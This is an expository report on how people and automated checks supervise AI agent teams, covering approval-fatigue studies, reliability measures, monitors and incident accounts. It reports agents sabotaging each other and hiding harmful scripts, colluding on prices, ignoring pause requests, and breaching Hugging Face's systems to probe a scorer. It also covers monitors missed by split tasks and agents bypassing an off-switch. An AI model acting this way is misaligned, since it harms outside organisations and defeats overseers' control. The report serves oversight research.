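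*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a simulated assistant running GPT-3.5. Each person supervised six everyday tasks, and the assistant's plan was flawed in three of them. Some people could edit the plan, some could correct individual steps, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the assistant got the right result.

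| Task | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Arrange a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving people made no consistent difference overall, but it helped when there was a specific fault they could correct. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them unless somebody split the step. The trip plan was fine, but the assistant usually picked an unsuitable itinerary, which only people reviewing its steps could correct. The alarm plan needed no changes, and editing it made the results worse.

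Participants who could edit the plans also judged the assistant no better on average than those who couldn't, and they reported more mental effort and frustration. Among those who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, depending on the task and group. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so these success rates are a poor guide to current agents. But a newer agent's flawed plan would probably look at least as plausible. Perhaps the engineer should change the lead's plan only to correct a fault they can name.

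Claude Code's users seem to examine plans more closely than individual actions. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections will be users changing their minds rather than catching mistakes. In another Anthropic analysis, people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

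### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission requests, most of them harmless. The underlying problem predates language models. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the automation, with less of the practice they need to step in when it fails.

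Anthropic measured how well people screen permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers in a programming study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

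Adding the testers to the automatic check would have stopped only 6 more of the 1,053 commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and the company that commissioned the test was about to make auto mode the default. An engineer protecting the company's own database would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

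The automatic check also does worse on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, the bug-fixing team's 2,000 tool calls would produce about eight false alarms, which is far less work for the engineer than 2,000 approval requests.

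People may also approve requests because the requests contain so little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line and little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. Of the 16 people surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 read permission prompts carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

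Asking people for permission less often doesn't necessarily make them answer more carefully. Yan (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to allow or refuse each action separately, another left the decisions to a model, and the third set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

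The group with rules answered about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that judged each action separately, but it blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. It also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the model did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then usually approved the action when asked. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, though some may have decided that they wanted the extra action after all. Setting up the rules also took time, so the group had no reliable time saving overall.

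### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, and an earlier figure from Anthropic was 93%. Neither rate measures how well users supervise the agent. Suppose a user approves 970 of 1,000 requests. If 30 were dangerous and the user refused those 30, the supervision was perfect. If 100 were dangerous and the user refused 30 requests at random, the user would have caught only about three of the dangerous ones.

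| Possible explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent rarely asks to do anything wrong | Few approved actions turn out to be harmful when somebody examines them later |
| Users aren't paying attention | Users approve planted dangerous requests almost as often, and as quickly, as harmless ones |
| Most requests are trivial | Users approve nearly all requests to list files but far fewer requests to delete them |

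These explanations can all be true at once. The experiment with paid testers supports the second, at least for people like them. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may use manual approval for different work, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of manual approval.

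People may also approve a request because refusing seems pointless. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still staying within the limit. The paper warns tool makers that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadline pressure instead of growing trust.

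### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code are less likely to approve each action individually, but they interrupt the agent more often. Blockchain News summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users step in when something seems unusual, so they may be replacing approval with monitoring.

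There are less flattering explanations. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the shift may just be people changing a setting. A turn without approval prompts can also contain more work, which leaves more to interrupt. And the figures don't show how many interruptions stopped a real mistake.

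Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than familiarity with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, with a model rating each user's expertise in the task. Novices reached a verified success, such as a passing test, in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

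This comparison is partly circular. The model classified users' expertise by what they asked the agent to verify and by who corrected whom, so people who supervised well were more likely to count as experts. Still, the result is consistent with the Python experiment, where programming skill predicted who fixed silent defects and experience with agents did not.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 code reviewers over about seven months in 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from programming agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't just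 becoming more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would have the same effect, since it gives reviewers more to approve and less to comment on. All four main agents received updates that year, and the study did not measure code quality directly. Counting the defects later found in approved changes would help settle the question. The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests spent longer in the queue.

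### Can AI help people review?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to follow the work as it happens. Agents usually provide a record of their steps for this purpose, but people can miss errors there too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people who used or reviewed the Magentic-UI agent. In the first, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed answers were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

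In the second study, participants identified 39% of the agent's wrong answers when its work was summarised as a flowchart of steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. This ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between formats. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

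In the final study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the record and compared this interface with the ordinary record alone. The counts in the first three rows are inferred from the published averages.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers missed | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
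| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more of them and were more confident about the ones they missed. The green ticks may be partly to blame, because a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand but followed the agent's account. The study had only 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

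Tests generated by an agent carry a similar risk. One participant in the Python experiment had the agent write tests and then ran them. This helps only if the person understands what the tests leave out. Another participant noticed that the supplied example didn't check whether the code ignored capital letters, tested this by hand and found a failure. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore suggest that future tools highlight requirements that no test has covered, although they didn't try this.

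The engineer could use disagreement between agents to choose which fixes to review. Anthropic recommends having one agent do a task and another verify it. If a second agent rejected three-quarters of the 16 wrong fixes and a tenth of the 24 correct ones, it would flag about 14 fixes, 12 of them wrong. About five in six flagged fixes would then contain an error, compared with two in five of all 40 fixes. If the second agent rejected half of the correct fixes instead of a tenth, it would flag 24, twice as many as the engineer can review. In both cases, the second agent would approve four wrong fixes, and the engineer might trust them more as a result.

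Of these kinds of help, the automatic check on Claude Code's actions has by far the largest measured gain over people working alone. It replaces the person's decision instead of helping the person make a better one.

### From one agent to several

An engineer with 40 agents has to notice which one needs attention before they can find its mistake. Research on people who control several vehicles or robots suggests this may be hard. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that oversight gets worse when one operator monitors several machines under time pressure or in cluttered conditions.

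*ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool for supervising several programming agents at once. Fourteen of the 16 participants preferred it to the ordinary interface, and on average they expected to supervise 1.44 more agents comfortably. Their ratings of their control and confidence in steering the agents rose slightly, but the increases were not statistically significant. These responses don't measure whether participants caught more mistakes, and in the Python experiment confidence was a poor indicator of whether people caught them.

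Teams also make mistakes that a reviewer can't see in one agent's log. In Claude Code, a helper receives the lead's instruction as if it came from the user, so everything the lead requests looks authorised. If the lead wrongly tells a helper to delete old customer records, the helper's log will show only that it followed instructions. Anthropic's automatic check therefore examines an assignment before the helper receives it, and the helper's full history of actions before the result goes back to the lead. An engineer reviewing the helper's work would likewise need to compare it with the user's original request.

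Human review remains the main safeguard in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. It also describes a way to compare systems by how much review they need. Two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy without help, but to reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. For the 40 fixes, that would be about 16 reviews with the first system and 12 with the second, and the engineer has time for only 12.

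## How predictable is a supervised team?

The engineer can review about 12 of the 40 fixes, so the company has to decide what to do with the other 28 based on what it expects from the team. "Predictable" could mean that the team gets the same result when it repeats a task, that somebody can forecast its performance before it starts, or that its actions stay within stated limits. A team can have any of these properties without the others. A team that fails a task every time is consistent. If a team always fixes about 24 of 40 bugs, the company can forecast the total without knowing which 24 it will fix. A team with erratic results may still stay within its limits.

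### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks often report pass@k, or coverage, which is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* runs. A company that depends on the agent every day cares more about pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all *k* runs. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k equals *p*ᵏ.

| Success per run | At least once in eight runs | All eight runs |
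|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 92% |

The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest also averages 90% per run, but it completes 90% of the tasks in all eight runs. It is much easier to supervise because people can learn which tasks not to give it. Both kinds of agent have the same average, so telling them apart requires running the same tasks several times.

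A team can be more or less consistent than its members. If five agents work in sequence and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the sequence succeeds only 77% of the time. Checks can make a team more consistent. If the cheap model gets up to three attempts at a bug and the test makes no errors, the chance of eight successes in a row rises from 1.7% to 59%. If the test accepts a quarter of the wrong fixes, the chance rises only to 23%.

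### Measuring reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents running 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and handled 26 customer-service requests from τ-bench. They attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of the data. The researchers used twelve measures of reliability in four groups.

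| Group | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | Outcomes varied a lot with every model |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Most agents coped with faulty tools, but rewording the instructions made several do worse |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Newer models estimate their overall success better, but often can't tell which tasks they will fail |
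| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

For each task, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 60% chance of fixing each bug would score 0.04 over many runs, while one that always fixes the same 24 of 40 bugs would score 1. With only five runs per task, chance inflates low scores, so an agent that succeeds half the time would average about 0.2 instead of 0.

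Over the two years of model releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where the agent has more freedom in how it works. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Results varied even with deliberate randomness turned off in the models that allowed it, partly because of small numerical differences in how servers process requests.

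The overall reliability score leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and deletes a database the other 1% would have a good average.

On both benchmarks, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found more consistent behavior in 1,140 runs of 19 tasks with six models. Agents usually picked the same tools in the same order and varied only the details of their requests. These tasks used simulated tools and probably left fewer ways to proceed than an open web search does. Varying the details did no measurable harm, but agents that varied their tools or the order succeeded less often.

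The same study found that the quality of the task description affected consistency more than the choice of model did. This is encouraging for the bug-fixing team, because a clearer assignment costs less than a stronger model. The study also found that runs usually diverged early, which gives the engineer a reason to look at the plan before the agents start.

### Do testers and approvers make results steadier?

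Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, measured consistency in teams by comparing a single agent with teams of three, five and seven agents on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. The three-agent team had a solver, a tester that could send work back, and a summariser. The five-agent team added an explorer, which examined the system before the solver started, and an approver, which could return work to the solver or the tester. The seven-agent team split planning from execution and added an agent to refine the solution. All the testers and approvers were models, so the experiment measured automated supervision.

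The table gives the results with GPT-5 mini. Consistency is the share of tasks solved in every run, out of those solved at least once.

| Agents | Accuracy | Tokens written, relative to one agent | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 1 | 42% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 2 | 46% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 2.4 | 36% |
| 7 | 31.5% | 4.2 | 46% |

Accuracy peaked at five agents, while cost rose roughly in line with team size. Consistency stayed below 50% at every team size. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, accuracy was about 10% at every size and consistency was 5% to 11%, so adding agents did little to make up for a weak model.

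Despite the drop to 36%, the five-agent team was, if anything, probably a little more consistent than the single agent. It had to succeed in five runs, which is harder than succeeding in the single agent's three. An agent or team with an 80% chance of solving a task in each run has a 51% chance of solving it in all three runs, but only a 33% chance of solving it in all five. The percentages imply that the five-agent team solved about 17 tasks in all five runs, and the single agent about 16 in all three.

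The decline at seven agents may also be due more to the time limit than to teamwork. The single agent ran out of time on an average of 3.3 tasks per run, and the seven-agent team on 50. A team with more time might have kept improving.

The approver had little effect because it rarely objected, sending work back in only 19 of the five-agent team's 257 task runs. Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents accept the way earlier agents have framed the problem, so once the tester agrees with the solver, the approver has little reason to disagree. They recommend telling checking agents to look actively for faults, but they didn't test this. They also ran the five-agent team with GPT-5.3-Codex, a stronger model, which raised accuracy to 71.5%. There was no single agent on the same model for comparison, so the result doesn't show what the other four agents contributed.

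### Forecasting performance

It is easier to predict which team structure will do best than how well it will do. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to their 260 results picked the best of five structures in 87% of held-out cases. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a version based only on the language models' general capability was right 54% of the time. But the full model explained only 37% of the variance in performance on held-out results, so its typical error was just 21% smaller than that of always predicting the average.

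These two results are compatible because difficulty that affects every structure equally doesn't change their ranking. If a forecast is 20 percentage points too high for all five structures, it still ranks them correctly. A company choosing between a single agent and a team may need only the ranking, but one that has promised to fix 30 bugs by Friday needs an accurate forecast of how many its agents will fix.

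Detailed measurements of how the agents coordinate added little to these forecasts. A simpler model with only general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36% of the variance. The held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks as the rest of the data. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, their model did not predict success on it well. That test is closer to the situation of a company with a new kind of work.

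Agents can also forecast their own success, but a forecast may be accurate on average without helping the engineer find mistakes. Suppose an agent reports 60% confidence in each of its 40 fixes, and 24 are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning it matches the success rate, but the engineer can't use it to pick out the 16 wrong fixes. For that, the agent needs discrimination, which means reporting higher confidence in its correct fixes than in its wrong ones.

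Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. On GAIA, most models' ratings were modestly useful for deciding which answers to trust. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than random at this, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The engineer therefore shouldn't choose which fixes to review from the agents' confidence alone, at least until the company has compared that confidence with the agents' results on its own bugs.

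Costs were hard to forecast too. Token use varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, and for most models it varied more on harder tasks. A hard cap makes the maximum bill predictable, but results then vary more because some runs reach the cap before finishing the task.

### Identical agents and shared mistakes

Agents that run on the same model can be too predictable. In the game-building test, 18 of 30 chose the same branch name. Anthropic also reports that when it asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked a group to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still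 ran into the same problems.

A group's risk depends on whether its members fail together. Suppose each of 40 agents has a 5% chance of damaging a shared database during a run. On average, two agents do damage per run, whether or not they fail together. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more do damage in the same run is well below one in a thousand. If they always make the same choice, all 40 do damage in one run out of 20 on average. Testing one agent would not distinguish these cases, because its failure rate is 5% in both.

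Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family. It also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that a monitor that looks at each agent separately can miss a harmful task if the agents have split it into parts that seem harmless. The team can then exceed its limits even though each agent appears to stay within its own.

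Some group behaviour reliably recurs without being requested. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, where each bought goods at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit from selling them. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

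Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested 15 such risks in simulations, with repeated trials under each condition. Sellers kept prices high together, majorities overrode experts, and agents dropped plans that met the required standards when a supposed authority preferred something else. The majority often prevailed even when the agent moderating the discussion initially disagreed with it. Warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed when agents still gained by ignoring them. Safeguards on individual agents did not prevent these failures either.

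Huang and colleagues also found that teams did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous. Agents followed clear roles, and they worked out a division of labour themselves when roles were very vague. When roles were partly specified, the agents' attempts to adapt clashed with the roles they already had. This is more evidence for writing complete assignments. It also suggests that a company can forecast some group failures if it tests the whole team under realistic conditions instead of one agent at a time.

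### Conflicting goals on one server

Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting the same program in different languages also tested whether agents stay within reasonable limits when their instructions conflict. Each agent had its own machine, and the program was on a fourth machine, where all three could change it. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and installed harmful code disguised as another agent's work. An agent running Opus 4.8 planned to give its script a random, innocent-looking name so the others would struggle to find it.

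How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unresolved after four hours. Conflicts between agents running Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models mostly ended within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, apologised in writing and asked a person to step in.

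Agents that end in a truce may have behaved badly before it. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this. The final outcome was highly consistent, but the agents broke sensible limits on the way to it. An evaluation that recorded only the outcome would miss these violations, as would a reviewer who looked only at the finished program.

The setup was unusually likely to produce conflict because the three instructions were incompatible, the agents had enough access to remove each other's permissions, and nobody was supervising them. A company can prevent much of this conflict by giving each agent its own copy of the program and letting only one person or agent change the shared version. But because of the differences between models, a company should still repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, even if nothing else about the team changes.

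### Can correctable agents form an uncorrectable team?

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people oversee it, change it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even if each agent is corrigible when the others are switched off.

"The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models an agent that can take an action, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The agent wants the same outcome as the person but isn't sure how good the action would be, which gives it a reason to wait. Suppose it thinks the action is equally likely to gain or lose $10. Acting at once is worth $0 on average. If it waits, a person who knows the true value will allow the action only if it gains money, so waiting is worth $5 on average.

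This reason is weaker if the person makes mistakes. In the mathematical version, the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how error-prone the person is. The agent prefers to wait when:

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*)

If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the agent waits when *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it acts rather than risk a wrong refusal.

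Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. Each agent controls one advertising campaign, and the same manager can stop either one unless its agent launches it without permission. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the total value is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. For each combination, the table lists the value agent 1 expects, then the value agent 2 expects.

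| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent cancels, each agent prefers to wait, because 0.49 is more than 0.48. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can do slightly better by launching (0.41 instead of 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03). Neither can then gain by changing its choice, so both launching is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in the example if agents can't choose at random. Both agents bypass the manager and expect a worse result than if both had waited.

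Agent 1 launches its own campaign because waiting would let the manager run only the other one, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Launching takes part of the budget away from the other campaign. The agents share a goal, but their different beliefs about how to achieve it are enough to cause the problem.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agents choose at the same time and can't communicate.
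- Their beliefs differ, stay fixed and are known to both.
- Each agent picks whatever has the highest expected value, given what the other does.
- The manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly.
- An agent can act without the manager's approval.

If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than acting. Correctability also carries over to a group of any size if the value of all the actions together is the sum of their separate values. Two fixes in unrelated parts of a program come close to this, but two changes to the same function may not, since each can work alone and fail in combination. Even a small fixed bonus for acting together can change whether an agent waits. With the threshold of 0.5, an agent that values its own action at 0.40 waits, but a bonus of 0.15 raises the value to 0.55, and the agent then prefers to act if the other agent does. Agrawal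 and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining values.

An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), showed that designers can in some cases make several agents correctable by giving them suitable beliefs about the situation and about how rational the person is. This is compatible with the later theorem, which shows only that a group can be uncorrectable.

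Neither result measures how often language models behave this way. A company can also remove the last assumption in the list by having the harness block any campaign launch or merge of a fix that a person hasn't approved. The agents then cannot act first, whatever they believe. The theorem is therefore a reason to enforce approval gates in software instead of relying on each agent to wait.

### Does human review make a team more predictable?

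No published experiment appears to have changed only the human review of an agent team and measured the effect on either the team's consistency or how often it broke its limits. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) comes closest. It compared two versions of a team that does social-science research, one with points where people decided whether work should continue and one without. The supervised version did substantially better, but it also prepared and analysed its data with fixed programs, while the other version used code written by a model. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to the people.

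Human review could make results less consistent while improving them. If a team always gets a particular bug wrong, its outcome consistency on that bug is 1. A reviewer who catches and corrects the mistake half the time raises the success rate from 0 to 50% but lowers the consistency to 0. For a bug that the team fixes 60% of the time, the same reviewer raises the success rate to 80% and the consistency from 0.04 to 0.36. A study of supervision would therefore need to report both success rate and consistency.

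*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) provides more direct evidence about automated checks. It tested overseers that adjust their caution to hold an agent's rate of misaligned behaviour near a chosen target. In the study, GPT-5.4 worked on software tasks under one to ten overseers running the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

| Target rate | Actual rate, one overseer | Actual rate, ten overseers |
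|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 19.4% |

One overseer came within about two percentage points of each target, and ten overseers came in slightly below it. This predictability is useful because a company could choose a rate in advance and get roughly that rate. But the result applies to a single working agent and to an average over many tasks. If 5% of the 40 fixes involved misaligned behaviour, the company would still have to identify the two affected fixes.

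An agent can also learn when to ask for help. *The Oversight Game* (2025) trained an agent in simulated tasks that penalized asking for oversight. Across the ten successful training runs, the agent asked for oversight on 98% to 100% of risky actions. It usually didn't ask about safe ones, but in one run it asked for oversight on 19% of them. With 2,000 tool calls, nearly all of them safe, the bug-fixing team's engineer would have almost 400 requests to answer at that rate.

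## What happened when large teams ran with and without working limits?

Most experiments on supervision use small teams or simulated tasks. In 2026, much larger groups of agents ran on real computer networks, and the companies responsible published accounts. In one case, 1,000 agents finished a hard job under several layers of limits. In others, a limit that people relied on was missing or failed, and agents broke into outside organisations' systems.

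| | Anthropic's second Fermat run | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's misconfigured tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Exploit a specified weakness in a test program | Retrieve a secret from a fictional target |
| Agents | 1,000 in one team | Tens of thousands working separately, of which about 1,200 made contact | One in each of seven runs |
| Limits intended | No internet, and checks on every action | No internet and no contact between agents | No internet |
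| Limits in force | The same | A sandbox with a weak point, and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | None on internet access |
| Human role | Set the task and limits, but did not steer | Responded to security alerts | Reviewed records after the runs |
| Outcome | A complete proof in 28.7 hours | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | Four incidents of unauthorised access to real systems |
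| How people could find or found problems | A check before each command or edit, and a later review | An alert six days after the attack ended | Searches of old records |

### A thousand agents and one theorem

Anthropic's September proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on the Prove2Me platform and on a researcher who occasionally set priorities. Zhang and colleagues removed both for the second run and gave one lead agent and 999 helpers a shared database, a code repository and ordinary programming tools. The agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and finished in 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days in September. They wrote about a third as many tokens, or roughly two million per agent, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

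Each agent worked in a sandbox on its own virtual machine. The sandbox could connect only to a gateway, which passed requests to the model, the repository and the database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the actions afterwards. Using separate machines also kept the agents from competing for resources. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

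The team had a considerable head start. It received 59 intermediate statements to prove on the way to the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the September proof. Whoever chose the intermediate statements had already done part of the lead's planning. The model was also newer, so the faster result doesn't show that 1,000 agents are better than a few dozen or that a researcher's guidance was unnecessary. While the agents worked, the only outside prompting was 19 automatic reminders to the lead of how much time remained, with encouragement to keep going.

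This task was unusually easy to confine. The agents needed nothing from the internet, and they were already allowed to communicate through a database that people could inspect. The September project had shown that the theorem could be proved in Lean, and Lean checked the result without relying on the agents' account of it. However, only the records of what the agents did, not a correct proof, can show that all 1,000 respected their limits.

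### How separate agents became a group

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone.

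Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside a shared internal service. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The unreleased model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

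The isolation failed because agents in separate sandboxes could all use that shared service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company also did not apply the system prompts, safety classifiers and automatic review that protect its products. It had monitors that read the models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. General security monitoring was still on and raised several alerts.

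OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, which gave agents a reason to look for another way to get the flags. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, and they spent days trying to fool that check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

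Agents on the board divided the work much as an official team would. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts to others. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. But the agents also interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

The agents' approvals offered no protection. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and ran the code. An approval gate must therefore verify who is giving approval. In the bug-fixing team, the harness should accept permission to merge a fix only from the engineer's own account, whatever the lead agent tells its helpers.

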